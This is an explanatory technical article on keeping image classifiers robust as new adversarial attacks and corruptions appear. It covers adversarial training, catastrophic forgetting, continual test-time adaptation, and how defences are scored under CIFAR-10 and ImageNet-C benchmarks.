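# Keeping a classifier robust as new input manipulations arrive over time

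## Background on classifiers, input manipulations and forgetting

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. A manipulation is any change to the picture that leaves its correct class the same, such as fog, sensor noise, or a pattern of tiny pixel changes that someone computed to cause an error. Developers can train a classifier to withstand the manipulations they know about, but others appear after release. Developers then have the difficult task of updating the classifier for the new manipulation without undoing its defence against the old ones.

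Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, consider an organisation that deploys a classifier trained against one known attack, which makes small changes to pixel values. Later a research group publishes an attack that shifts pixels to slightly different positions, and the deployed model has no defence against it. The organisation wants a quick fix because attackers can exploit this weakness until the model is updated. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the model classified 69.7% of test images correctly under the first attack and 2.08% under the second. A short round of further training on the second attack alone raised accuracy under that attack to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under the first to 45.45%.

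### How a classifier computes and learns

A neural-network classifier turns an image into one score per class. These scores are the logits. They can be any size, positive or negative, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In this example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. A confident wrong prediction therefore has a much higher loss than a confident right one.

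Training lowers this loss by gradient updates. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights $\theta$ raises the loss fastest, so training moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta L$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Each update uses a small group of images, called a batch, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch. Fine-tuning is the same procedure started from weights that have already been trained. It is usually much shorter. For example, Dai and colleagues train for 100 epochs at first and fine-tune for 10.

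Many image networks also contain batch normalisation layers. Each layer of a network produces a number of channels, and a channel is a grid of values that respond to some pattern in the image. During training, a batch normalisation layer computes the mean $\mu_B$ and variance $\sigma_B^2$ of a channel over the current batch and rescales every value $a$ in that channel:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_B^2 + c}}, \qquad a' = \gamma \hat{a} + \beta$$

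Here $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets the scale $\gamma$ and the shift $\beta$ like any other weights. The layer also keeps running averages of the batch means and variances. After deployment, it normally uses these averages instead of the current batch's mean and variance, so the prediction for one image does not depend on the other images in the batch.

The stored averages fit the training images, so they normalize foggy or noisy images poorly. Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 on clear photographs, and fog changes these to 6 and 1. Normalizing with the stored figures then gives the channel a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but training tuned the later layers for 0 and 1. The problem lies in the inputs to those layers rather than in their weights.

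Training data are the labelled images used to set the model's weights. Test data are labelled images that researchers hold back to measure accuracy. Deployment data are the unlabelled images that users or cameras send to the finished model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. ImageNet, the larger standard collection, has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and researchers usually test on a further 50,000. Most experiments on deployment simulate it. The researcher manipulates the test images, feeds them to the model in order, and uses the labels only for scoring.

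### Corruptions

A corruption, such as fog, is a manipulation that nobody aimed at the model. An adversarial attack searches a stated set of allowed changes for one that makes a particular model err. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, describe corruption robustness as average accuracy over the corruptions a model is likely to meet, and adversarial robustness as accuracy under the worst small change available. Because corruptions don't depend on the model, researchers can generate corrupted images once and share them as a fixed dataset, whereas they must run an attack separately against each model and repeat it after each update.

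Most work on corruptions still uses ImageNet-C, a dataset built by Hendrycks and Dietterich. They applied 15 corruptions, in four groups, to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

| Group | Corruption | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | Low light |
| | Shot noise | Electronic noise from the discrete nature of light |
| | Impulse noise | Bit errors; coloured "salt and pepper" specks |
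| Blur | Defocus blur | A picture out of focus |
| | Frosted glass blur | A view through a frosted window |
| | Motion blur | A camera that moves quickly |
| | Zoom blur | A camera that moves rapidly towards the object |
| Weather | Snow | Falling snow that hides parts of the scene |
| | Frost | Ice crystals on a lens or window |
| | Fog | A computed fog cloud, different for each image |
| | Brightness | Changing daylight |
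| Digital | Contrast | Unusually high or low contrast |
| | Elastic transformation | Small regions stretched or squeezed |
| | Pixelation | A low-resolution image enlarged |
| | JPEG | Artefacts of lossy compression |

Every corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of each image. CIFAR-10-C applies the same scheme to the CIFAR-10 test images. The designers also added one spare corruption per group for development, so some later papers count 19 corruptions.

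They scored models over all five severities together. Research on adaptation has tended to use only the harshest, severity 5. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier papers in doing this, which for ImageNet-C means testing on 750,000 images. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object completely. A low score at severity 5 therefore reflects both the model's weakness and images that hold too little information to classify. Methods can still be compared on the same images, but the percentages are a poor guide to accuracy in ordinary bad weather.

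Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers to use ImageNet-C only for testing, not for training. Methods that adapt during deployment update their weights on these images, though without the labels, so their scores measure something different from what the dataset was built to measure.

### Four attacks and their budgets

An attack needs a budget, which limits how far it may change the image. Without one, it could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Four attacks appear repeatedly in research on continual defence, and their budgets restrict different things.

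The L2 and L∞ attacks both add a number $\delta_i$ to each pixel value. The L2 limit applies to the overall size of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \epsilon$. On CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.5$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values, so the largest change allowed, spread evenly, is about 2 of the 255 brightness steps per value. The attack could instead change a single value by half the full range. The L∞ limit applies to each value separately. At the usual $\epsilon = 8/255$, each value can change by up to 8 steps. Each limit allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing one value by half the range is about sixteen times the L∞ limit, while changing every value by 8 steps gives an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

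The spatial attack, StAdv, moves pixels rather than changing their colours directly. In *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) give each pixel of the new image a small displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ to a location in the old image and copy the colour from there, blending the four nearest pixels if the location falls between pixels. The attack searches for displacements that make the classifier err. Pixel-wise limits make little sense for such a change, because shifting the whole picture by one pixel is unnoticeable to a person but produces a large L2 distance. Xiao and colleagues instead penalise differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, so that the image bends smoothly. On an ImageNet-like set, people asked to pick the more realistic of an original and its altered copy chose the copy 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

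StAdv's budget is the least clearly defined of the four. Dai and colleagues report a bound of 0.05 and credit it to Xiao and colleagues, but the original paper uses 0.05 as the weight of the smoothness penalty and sets no hard limit on displacement. It is safer to read 0.05 as a strength setting than as a distance in pixels.

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) describe ReColorAdv (ReColor for short), which applies one function $f$ to the colour of every pixel, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. The attack might turn all the reds slightly pink, for example. It works in CIELUV, a colour space that separates lightness from hue and in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive. Each of the three colour coordinates can change by at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a penalty keeps similar colours changing in similar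 ways. Because a uniform change preserves edges and shading, ReColor can change individual pixels more than an L∞ attack can before anyone notices. It cut the accuracy of one undefended CIFAR-10 classifier from 92.2% to 3.0%.

Training against one of these attacks only partly protects a model against the others. In Laidlaw and Feizi's tests, a model trained against the L∞ attack had 50.6% accuracy under ReColor but only 16.0% under StAdv. A model trained against StAdv had 8.0% under ReColor and 0.5% under L∞. They attribute this to the L∞ and ReColor attacks both working pixel by pixel, while StAdv moves features across pixels. This seems plausible, though the asymmetry between attacks that alter the same pixels in different ways suggests that this explanation is incomplete.

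### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

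The inner part looks for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most on image $x$. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. The budget determines the set $S$ of allowed changes. StAdv and ReColor fit the same scheme, but use displacements and colour functions, respectively, instead of added numbers.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

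$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right)$$

The gradient is now with respect to the image, since the weights stay fixed during the search. Only its sign is used, so every pixel value moves up or down by $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value outside the budget back to the edge of the allowed range. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues use seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. For example, a pixel value of 120 in the original image may range from 112 to 128. If the search has brought it to 127 and a higher value raises the loss, the next step gives 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

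Seven such steps per image require seven extra passes through the network before each weight update, which makes adversarial training slow. The defence also lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on unmanipulated images. Their network reached 95.2% on clean CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

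The formulation is appealing because no attack within $S$ can succeed if the loss is small for every change in $S$. But PGD finds high points of the loss without proving that they are the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found very similar final losses, which is decent evidence that gradient-based searches will not do much better. This is not evidence about changes outside $S$, which newly published attacks typically use.

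### Catastrophic forgetting and the usual remedies

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of an earlier ability when a model's weights change to suit something new. The same weights serve both abilities, so gradient updates can degrade the old one if the new training loss contains no term for it.

Continual learning, the study of models that learn a sequence of tasks, has three classic families of methods for reducing forgetting. The first penalizes changes to the weights, often more heavily for the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The second, replay, mixes stored or regenerated examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. The third adds parameters, such as a small module for each task, and freezes some or all of the old weights.

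### What the defender knows

Which of these remedies a defender can use depends on the information that comes with the new manipulation.

In the easiest setting, the defender knows the attack and still has the labelled training data. Dai and colleagues study this setting and call the task continual adaptive robustness (CAR). The defender can run the new attack on every training image and reuse the existing labels, since a manipulation leaves the correct label unchanged. Replay is also easy, because the defender knows the old attacks and can run them again against the current weights. Time is scarce, however. The defender can always retrain from scratch against all known attacks, but this leaves the classifier vulnerable for longer.

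A defender is lucky if an attack has been published. Dai and colleagues point out that an adversary may find an attack privately and use it, and that the defender would then need to detect and reconstruct it. Until then, the defender may have only a few manipulated inputs that someone has caught and labelled. These aren't enough to determine the attack's budget or search method, and a large network can memorise them without becoming robust to the next manipulated input.

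In the remaining setting, the classifier gets no labels and no signal of when conditions change. For example, a car drives from sunshine into fog and then snow, and its classifier receives only the camera images it must classify. Test-time adaptation (TTA) updates the deployed model on those images, and continual test-time adaptation (CTTA) does so while the conditions keep changing. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rules. Adaptation starts from the source model, which is the model before deployment. The original training data are unavailable, often for privacy reasons, so ordinary replay is ruled out or severely restricted. Each batch arrives once, and the method usually gets a single forward and backward pass to learn from it.

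Forgetting takes a different form under these rules. Maharana and colleagues observe that most CTTA methods try to protect the source model's general ability rather than its performance on each condition already passed. Because no correct labels arrive, the model must be updated using its own outputs, for instance by treating its predictions as correct labels (pseudo-labels). Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and training on them makes later predictions, and therefore later pseudo-labels, worse. The survey calls this error accumulation, and it can ruin a model even when the corruption never changes.

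## What the defender must achieve and how it is scored

A defender who expects more attacks needs a target that covers the time before anyone reports a new attack, the hours or days of repair, and the time afterward. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set out such a target, adversarial resilience, and then simplify it to continual adaptive robustness (CAR).

### Adversarial resilience

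The definition starts from $K_A(t)$, the set of every attack space the attacker knows at time $t$. An attack space is the set of all changes that a budget allows. $K_A(t)$ never shrinks, because an attacker who has discovered a manipulation can always use it again. A better method of searching the same L2 changes adds nothing to $K_A(t)$, because the attack space is unchanged.

Let $L(M, K)$ be the error of model $M$ under the attacks in $K$. Suppose that the attacker's set grows from $K_{\text{old}}$ to $K_{\text{new}}$ at time $t'$. A resilient defence meets four conditions:

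- Error under the old attacks stays within a tight limit, $L(M_{t'}, K_{\text{old}}) \le \tau_{\text{known}}$.
- Error under the enlarged set stays within a looser limit, $L(M_{t'}, K_{\text{new}}) \le \tau_{\text{new}}$, although the model has never trained on the new attack.
- After a grace period $\Delta t$, an updated model meets the tight limit for the enlarged set, $L(M_{t'+\Delta t}, K_{\text{new}}) \le \tau_{\text{known}}$.
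- Error on clean images never exceeds $\tau_{\text{clean}}$.

The defender has to do this with the original training data, the attacks known at the start, and whatever manipulated inputs have already reached the deployed model. Those inputs come without labels or clean originals, and adversarial training usually needs many examples. An attacker who knows that the model learns from incoming images can also poison it by submitting images chosen to damage it.

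### Continual adaptive robustness

CAR adds a set $K_D(t)$ of attack spaces that the defender knows. The defender can run any attack in this set on the labelled training images, so missing labels are no longer a problem. Attackers also can't poison the model through user inputs, since it no longer trains on them. The defender still has to work fast and avoid forgetting.

For example, a defender might have a tight limit of 50% error, a loose limit of 75%, a clean limit of 20% and a grace period of two days. Both sides know the L2 attack from the start. The attacker privately discovers the spatial attack StAdv on day 100, and a research group publishes it on day 130.

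| Days | Attacker knows | Defender knows | Highest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | L2 | L2 | 50% under L2 |
| 100–129 | L2, StAdv | L2 | 75% under both |
| 130–131 | L2, StAdv | L2, StAdv | 75% under both |
| 132 onwards | L2, StAdv | L2, StAdv | 50% under both |

The clean limit applies throughout. These limits are invented, but the CIFAR-10 models that Dai and colleagues trained in 2025 show how they would work. The model trained on L2 alone has 30.3% error under L2, so it passes until day 99. It then fails, with about 98% error under StAdv. Further training on StAdv alone brings the error under both attacks to 58.95%, which meets the limit for the grace period but not the one from day 132. Training on whichever attack gives the higher loss on each image brings that error down to 48.68%. That update took four hours and left clean error at 16.27%, so it meets every limit from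 day 132.

The grace period begins when the attacker finds the new attack under resilience, but only when the defender learns of it under CAR, so CAR does not limit how long a private attack can remain in use. CAR also applies only the loose limit to the whole set of attacks while one is unknown or recent. Read literally, it would let error under L2 rise from 30% to 75% between days 100 and 131, whereas resilience holds old attacks to the tight limit when a new one appears. CAR's wording seems to allow this rise by accident, since few defenders would accept it.

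In their position paper, Dai and colleagues defend the simplification with three events that could follow a deployment. A research group may publish an attack, which enlarges both the attacker's and the defender's sets. An adversary may find one privately, which enlarges only the attacker's set. The company's own security team may also find one, which enlarges the defender's set. The argument is convincing for publications and internal discoveries, because the defender then has the attack's specification. For an adversary's private discovery, CAR only caps the damage.

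The 2025 version of CAR by Dai and colleagues is narrower still. It drops the attacker's set and the clean limit, and measures error only over attacks the defender knows. This is easier to test because nobody can list the attacks that only the attacker knows. Their experiments also measure clean accuracy and accuracy under attacks the model has not trained on. Both are needed because a defence could meet the narrower definition while misclassifying many ordinary images or having no protection against the next attack.

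### Average, union and composed scores

CAR does not specify how to combine several attacks into one error figure. If a model's accuracies under $n$ attacks are $a_1, \dots, a_n$, its average accuracy is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_i$. Union accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack. An attacker who can choose which attack to use on each image can reduce the model's accuracy to the union accuracy.

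The separate accuracies don't determine the union. Suppose a model has 70% accuracy under one attack and 60% under another, so that out of 100 images it misclassifies 30 under the one and 40 under the other. If the 30 failures are all among the 40, the model fails on 40 images in total and the union accuracy is 60%. If the two groups don't overlap at all, it fails on 70 images and the union accuracy is 30%. The average is 65% in both cases. For any number of attacks,

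$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \sum_i (1 - a_i)\right) \;\le\; \text{union accuracy} \;\le\; \min_i a_i .$$

Composed attacks are harsher because the attacker may apply several manipulations to the same image in turn. In the position paper, Dai and colleagues define the composed error by the worst such sequence. A model might recognise a face after a slight colour change or a slight warp alone, yet fail when both are applied. If every attack can leave the image unchanged, adding a step cannot lower the worst-case loss, so composed accuracy is never higher than union accuracy. Dai and colleagues consider union and composed scores more realistic for security, since an attacker would keep using any weakness that works.

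The 2025 experiments by Dai and colleagues show how far apart the scores can be. The table gives percentage scores for one CIFAR-10 model as it faces four attacks in turn. Each update trains the model on the newest attack only. The average and union cover the attacks known at that stage.

| Latest training | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | ReColor | Average | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 69.70 | 2.08 | 28.41 | 44.94 | 69.70 | 69.70 | 8.68 |
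| StAdv | 45.45 | 54.50 | 6.09 | 41.98 | 49.98 | 41.05 | 2.78 |
| L∞ | 70.53 | 11.17 | 41.63 | 63.46 | 41.11 | 7.95 | 1.57 |
| ReColor | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 42.26 | 2.49 | 3.11 |

At the end, the union accuracy is 2.5%, so an attacker who can choose freely among the attacks succeeds almost every time. The average of 42% would make the defence look only mediocre. After the StAdv update, the union accuracy of 41.05% is close to its upper bound of 45.45%, so most images that fail under L2 must also fail under StAdv. This suggests that some images are hard for this model.

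The choice of score can change which method ranks higher. After all four attacks, the update that trains on the highest-loss attack for each image had 57.71% average accuracy and 36.02% union accuracy. An update that samples one attack per batch and adds a penalty on changes to the logits had 58.85% average accuracy and 34.92% union accuracy.

### Measuring what a model has forgotten

One simple measure of forgetting is the model's accuracy under an attack just after training on it, minus its accuracy under the same attack at the end of the sequence. For the model in the table, the drop is 3.2 points for L2, 50.6 for StAdv and 12.0 for L∞.

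Accuracy under L2 attacks fell by 24 points after the StAdv update and recovered after the L∞ update, probably because L2 and L∞ attacks both change pixel values directly. Reporting scores only from the start and end of the sequence would hide the period when the deployed model was much weaker against a known attack. Publishing scores for every attack after every update is safer.

### Scoring a model that adapts on its own

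Resilience combines an active attacker with missing labels. CAR keeps the attacker and supplies the labels. Continual test-time adaptation (CTTA) keeps the labels missing and usually has no attacker. Maharana and colleagues set it out formally as a source model with weights $\theta^S$ that meets a series of image distributions $\mathcal{T}_1, \mathcal{T}_2, \dots$, such as noise and then fog. The classes stay the same. At each step the model receives one unlabelled batch $B_t$, classifies it, and updates:

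$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(B_t; \theta^t), \qquad \theta^0 = \theta^S .$$

Without labels, source data or marked boundaries, the loss $L$ can depend only on the images and the model's own outputs. The standard problem also allows no reset to $\theta^S$. Researchers score each batch when it arrives and usually report the mean error over the whole stream. If $e(\theta, B)$ is the share of batch $B$ that weights $\theta$ misclassify, the online score is

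$$E_{\text{online}} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} e(\theta^t, B_t) .$$

Each corruption contributes to this score only while it is present, so a single pass through the corruptions doesn't measure how much accuracy a model keeps on earlier ones. For example, two methods that both reach 80% accuracy on noise and then 80% on fog have equal online scores, even if one model would still have 78% accuracy when noise returned and the other would have 35%.

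Maharana and colleagues write that the standard protocol evaluates both adaptation and resistance to forgetting. It measures forgetting only indirectly, when damage to the model's general ability raises its error on later corruptions. Their CIFAR-10-C results seem to include an example. On Gaussian noise, the first corruption in the stream, TENT, a method that trains a few weights on every batch, has 24.8% error. A simpler method that recalculates normalisation statistics and trains no weights has 28.1%. On contrast changes, the twelfth corruption, TENT has 20.3% error and the simpler method 12.6%. Their mean errors over the stream are almost identical, at 20.7% and 20.4%. These figures suggest that TENT's updates gradually harmed the model, but they don't show how well the updated model would handle Gaussian noise.

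Testing retention directly takes extra runs:

- After the stream, or at intervals during it, the researcher switches off adaptation and tests the model on labelled images with the earlier corruptions. Adaptation must be off, because otherwise the model can relearn a corruption during the test.
- The researcher tests the frozen model on clean images and compares it with the source model. This comes close to testing the stated aim of most CTTA methods.
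- The stream itself brings back an earlier corruption. Here the first few batches matter most, since the average over the whole return mixes what the model retained with what it relearned.

CIFAR-10-C applies all its corruptions to the same 10,000 photographs, so a model that has finished the stream has already adapted to 15 versions of each test image. Setting some photographs aside for the retention tests would avoid this overlap.

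Recovery time also has a counterpart in CTTA. It can be measured as the number of batches after a change of corruption before error settles near the level the method reaches when it adapts to that corruption alone. With batches of 200 images, a CIFAR-10-C corruption lasts 50 batches. A method that recovers after five batches and one that recovers after 30 could have similar mean errors if the slower one ends at a lower error, but the faster one would work better in a car for the first few thousand images after it enters fog.

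### How the stream is built

The same method can look stable or fragile depending on how the corruptions are sequenced. Maharana and colleagues describe several sequence designs that differ mainly in how predictable the changes are.

| Design | What happens | What it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt sequence | Each corruption lasts for a fixed number of images, then the next begins | Adaptation to a sudden change | Regular lengths and a predictable order |
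| Gradual change | Severity shifts slowly, or a new corruption slowly replaces the old one | Adaptation without a clear boundary | Long, still predictable phases |
| Recurring cycle | Earlier corruptions return, in a fixed or irregular order | Retention and the reuse of earlier learning | Averages can mix memory with relearning |
| Random durations | Corruptions come and go for varying lengths of time | Short exposures and frequent switches | Results depend on how the lengths are drawn |

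The abrupt sequence is the usual choice, but its length varies. For ImageNet-C, Maharana and colleagues use 5,000 images per corruption, while *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* uses all 50,000. Damage that builds up over many updates may appear only in the longer stream. Some researchers repeat the full sequence, often ten times, which makes 1.5 million images for CIFAR-10-C.

Gradual streams come in two kinds. CCC, a benchmark for very long runs, blends neighbouring corruptions by slowly changing their intensity. Continual Gradual Shifts instead makes images with the old corruption less likely to be drawn and images with the new one more likely. Batches near the change therefore contain images of both kinds, but these batches are only a small part of the stream.

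The benchmark Continual Dynamic Change makes the duration of each corruption random. It draws the probabilities of the corruptions from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to one. A parameter $\delta$ controls how often the corruption switches. Small values give long phases much like the abrupt sequence, a value of 1 gives a moderate mixture, and a value of 10 makes switches very frequent. Short phases leave a method too few images to adapt to a corruption before it ends. They can also cause negative transfer, where an adjustment that helped with one corruption makes the next one harder.

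The order in which classes appear is a separate source of difficulty. Most experiments shuffle the images, but a motorway camera may record almost nothing except cars for several minutes. Practical Test-Time Adaptation, another test design, draws batches dominated by a few classes while the corruption also changes. Batch normalisation then computes its mean and variance from an unbalanced sample, so a method that depends on them can fail even in weather it has handled before.

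### Order, time and a missing benchmark

Maharana and colleagues warn that methods can implicitly exploit the fixed order of the usual CTTA sequence. The order of attacks matters too. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 model trained only on L2 had 33.69% accuracy under ReColor, while one trained only on L∞ had 56.27%, so a defender who starts with L∞ has less accuracy to gain when ReColor arrives. Dai and colleagues also tested the order L∞, StAdv, ReColor, L2. The general trends held, but the benefit of their method varied. The two orders they tested are a small sample of the 24 possible with four attacks.

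The time for each update also needs to be reported separately, because the grace period applies to each new attack. After the fourth attack, updating on the highest-loss attack took 8.45 hours and updating with the logit penalty took 3.35 hours, and their union accuracies differed by about one point. Retraining from scratch with the highest-loss attack took 61.09 hours and reached 37.44%. This comparison is biased in favour of retraining, because Dai and colleagues count its hours only up to the best epoch, which a defender would not know in advance, but count all ten epochs of fine-tuning. None of these times include implementing the attack, checking the new model or releasing it.

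In their position paper, Dai and colleagues called for a standard CAR benchmark and noted that scoring a fixed sequence of attacks before and after each update would ignore both attack order and running time. A useful benchmark would need several orders, a set of attack spaces with stated budgets, and some held-out attacks to test the loose limit. It would have to rerun the attacks against every updated model, with searches strong enough to find the model's weaknesses. Scores after each update would include accuracy under the union of known attacks, under each attack separately and on clean inputs, along with running time in hours on the same hardware. The limits also need values, because without them researchers can rank methods but can't say whether any of them achieves CAR.

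No shared benchmark of this kind seems to have appeared by October 2026, though a small one could easily go unnoticed. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, cites CAR as a problem definition and MultiRobustBench as a way to test against many attacks. MultiRobustBench covers 16 models and nine attacks at 20 strengths, but it evaluates finished models rather than a series of updates.

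Papers on sequences of attacks have used incompatible rules. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) allows the defender a few examples of each attack and limited memory. *Defense without Forgetting* (Zhou and Hua, 2024) also presents continual defence as a new problem and proposes its own baseline. *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) runs seven attacks in sequence on ImageNet and reports accuracy against each, from 60.71% to 64.14%, but not union accuracy. By the bounds above, the union accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 60.71%.

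In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study updates from a small number of examples. The *Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* (2026) include a reordered sequence of five attacks. Their method beats the next best by 4.3 to 4.8 points under every attack in it, which is useful evidence that its lead doesn't depend on one order. The supplement reports each method's total computation but not the time per update. The sequence includes PGD, a one-step relative of it called FGSM, and AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger searches, all of which look for changes to pixel values within L2 or L∞ budgets. Under CAR's definition, a new search within a budget the defender already knows doesn't count as a new attack, so success on such a sequence is weak evidence about how the same defence would cope with StAdv or ReColor.

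## Why training on a new manipulation weakens the defence against old ones

One CIFAR-10 model lost 24 points of accuracy under L2 attacks after a round of training on StAdv. The cause could be forgetting, where the update overwrites weights that the L2 defence needed, even though other values of those weights would have withstood both attacks. It could also be conflict, where no model of that kind can withstand each attack as well as a model specialised for that attack. Replay can reduce forgetting, but in a conflict it only shifts accuracy from one attack to the other, so the defender needs a different kind of model or has to accept lower accuracy.

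### Telling forgetting from conflict

Separating the causes takes three models with the same architecture, all tested under the old attack. One trains on the old attack alone, one trains on both attacks together, and one trains on the old attack and then the new. If their accuracies are $a_{\text{single}}$, $a_{\text{joint}}$ and $a_{\text{seq}}$, then

$$\text{conflict} \approx a_{\text{single}} - a_{\text{joint}}, \qquad \text{forgetting} \approx a_{\text{joint}} - a_{\text{seq}} .$$

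The two estimates add up to the whole drop. The numbers below are invented.

| | Single | Joint | Sequential | Conflict | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack pair A | 60% | 55% | 30% | 5 points | 25 points |
| Attack pair B | 60% | 34% | 30% | 26 points | 4 points |

Accuracy falls from 60% to 30% for both defenders. A better way of updating could recover most of the loss with pair A, but with pair B, even retaining everything learned about the old attack would recover only about 4 percentage points.

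The split depends on how good the joint model is. A small network may lack the capacity for two defences that a larger one could hold, so the conflict estimate applies only to the architecture tested. If the joint model gets as many updates as the specialist but divides them between two attacks, it trains half as much on each, and some of the apparent conflict is unfinished training. A model trained on the attacks in sequence can also outperform the joint model, because learning one attack first can help with the next. Zhou and Hua's proposed remedy, which updates a model sequentially, beats their joint model in several cases.

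A weak test attack can distort all three accuracies. In gradient masking, a model's gradients don't help an attack find inputs that fool it, but the model is still easy to fool by other means. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) reports a clear case on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. A model trained against L∞ attacks had 78.1% accuracy under an L2 version of PGD but 14.0% under an L2 attack that uses no gradients. Its first layer ignored pixel values below about 0.3, and most MNIST pixels are zero, so small changes to most pixels didn't affect the loss and PGD had no gradient to follow.

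### Forgetting in short sequences

Zhou and Hua compared sequential and joint training on short sequences of attacks. They used ten-step PGD and one-step FGSM, both within an L∞ budget of 8/255, and counted clean images as a third condition. At each stage of sequential training, they ran standard adversarial training on the newest condition alone. For each two-stage sequence, the table gives the final accuracy on the earlier condition, the joint model's accuracy on that condition, and the gap between the two.

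| Sequence | CIFAR-10 sequential | Joint | Gap | CIFAR-100 sequential | Joint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, then FGSM | 70.60 | 86.10 | 15.5 | 42.27 | 56.44 | 14.2 |
| FGSM, then clean | 34.90 | 57.65 | 22.8 | 25.98 | 35.88 | 9.9 |
| Clean, then PGD | 71.09 | 72.58 | 1.5 | 40.58 | 46.01 | 5.4 |
| PGD, then clean | 15.19 | 44.86 | 29.7 | 20.21 | 22.54 | 2.3 |
| FGSM, then PGD | 34.90 | 49.81 | 14.9 | 24.08 | 35.27 | 11.2 |
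| PGD, then FGSM | 17.14 | 42.56 | 25.4 | 20.89 | 21.45 | 0.6 |

Every gap is positive, so the sequential models forgot something in all twelve cases. Zhou and Hua conclude that models forget more when training moves from hard to easy attacks than when it moves from easy to hard. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST results fit this, and the difference on MNIST is large. Accuracy under PGD ended at 2.56% after training moved from PGD to FGSM, while accuracy under FGSM ended at 96.48% after the opposite move. On CIFAR-100, however, all three pairs go the other way. Moving from hard to easy attacks therefore causes much more forgetting in some settings, but not in all.

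Their three-stage CIFAR-10 sequences give a rough record of each step. The middle rows below come from the two-stage runs, and the "about" figures come from runs that trained on that condition last.

| Order | Stage | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to easy | PGD | | | about 45 |
| | then FGSM | | 60.24 | 17.14 |
| | then clean | 84.59 | 36.80 | 21.87 |
| Easy to hard | Clean | about 84 | | |
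| | then FGSM | 70.60 | 49.30 | |
| | then PGD | 70.93 | 40.70 | 44.04 |

For PGD followed by FGSM, the three accuracies are about 45%, 42.56% and 17.14%, so conflict accounts for a drop of roughly 3 points and forgetting for about 25. The conflict should be small because both attacks search the same set of changes, and a model that withstood the whole set would withstand both.

Some of these figures may be unreliable. The paper gives two values, 57.65% and 47.65%, for the joint model's accuracy under FGSM when FGSM is paired with clean images. If the lower figure is right, the result for that pair also reverses on CIFAR-10. After the full easy-to-hard sequence, accuracy is lower under FGSM than under PGD, although PGD is the stronger search within the same budget. Differences of a few points in these tables probably mean little.

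### Testing the explanations

Zhou and Hua suggest that an easy attack is so simple to learn that the model overfits to it. The CIFAR-10 results support a version of this. After the FGSM stage, the model had 60.24% accuracy under FGSM, ten points more than the joint model, but very low accuracy under PGD. This would happen if the model had learned to defeat a one-step search without learning to resist all perturbations within the budget. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under FGSM was still below the joint model's after FGSM training, and accuracy under PGD barely fell. The experiments lack a control model trained on FGSM alone and tested under PGD. If it also scored around 17%, the drop would reflect the weakness of FGSM as a training attack more than the loss of an earlier defence.

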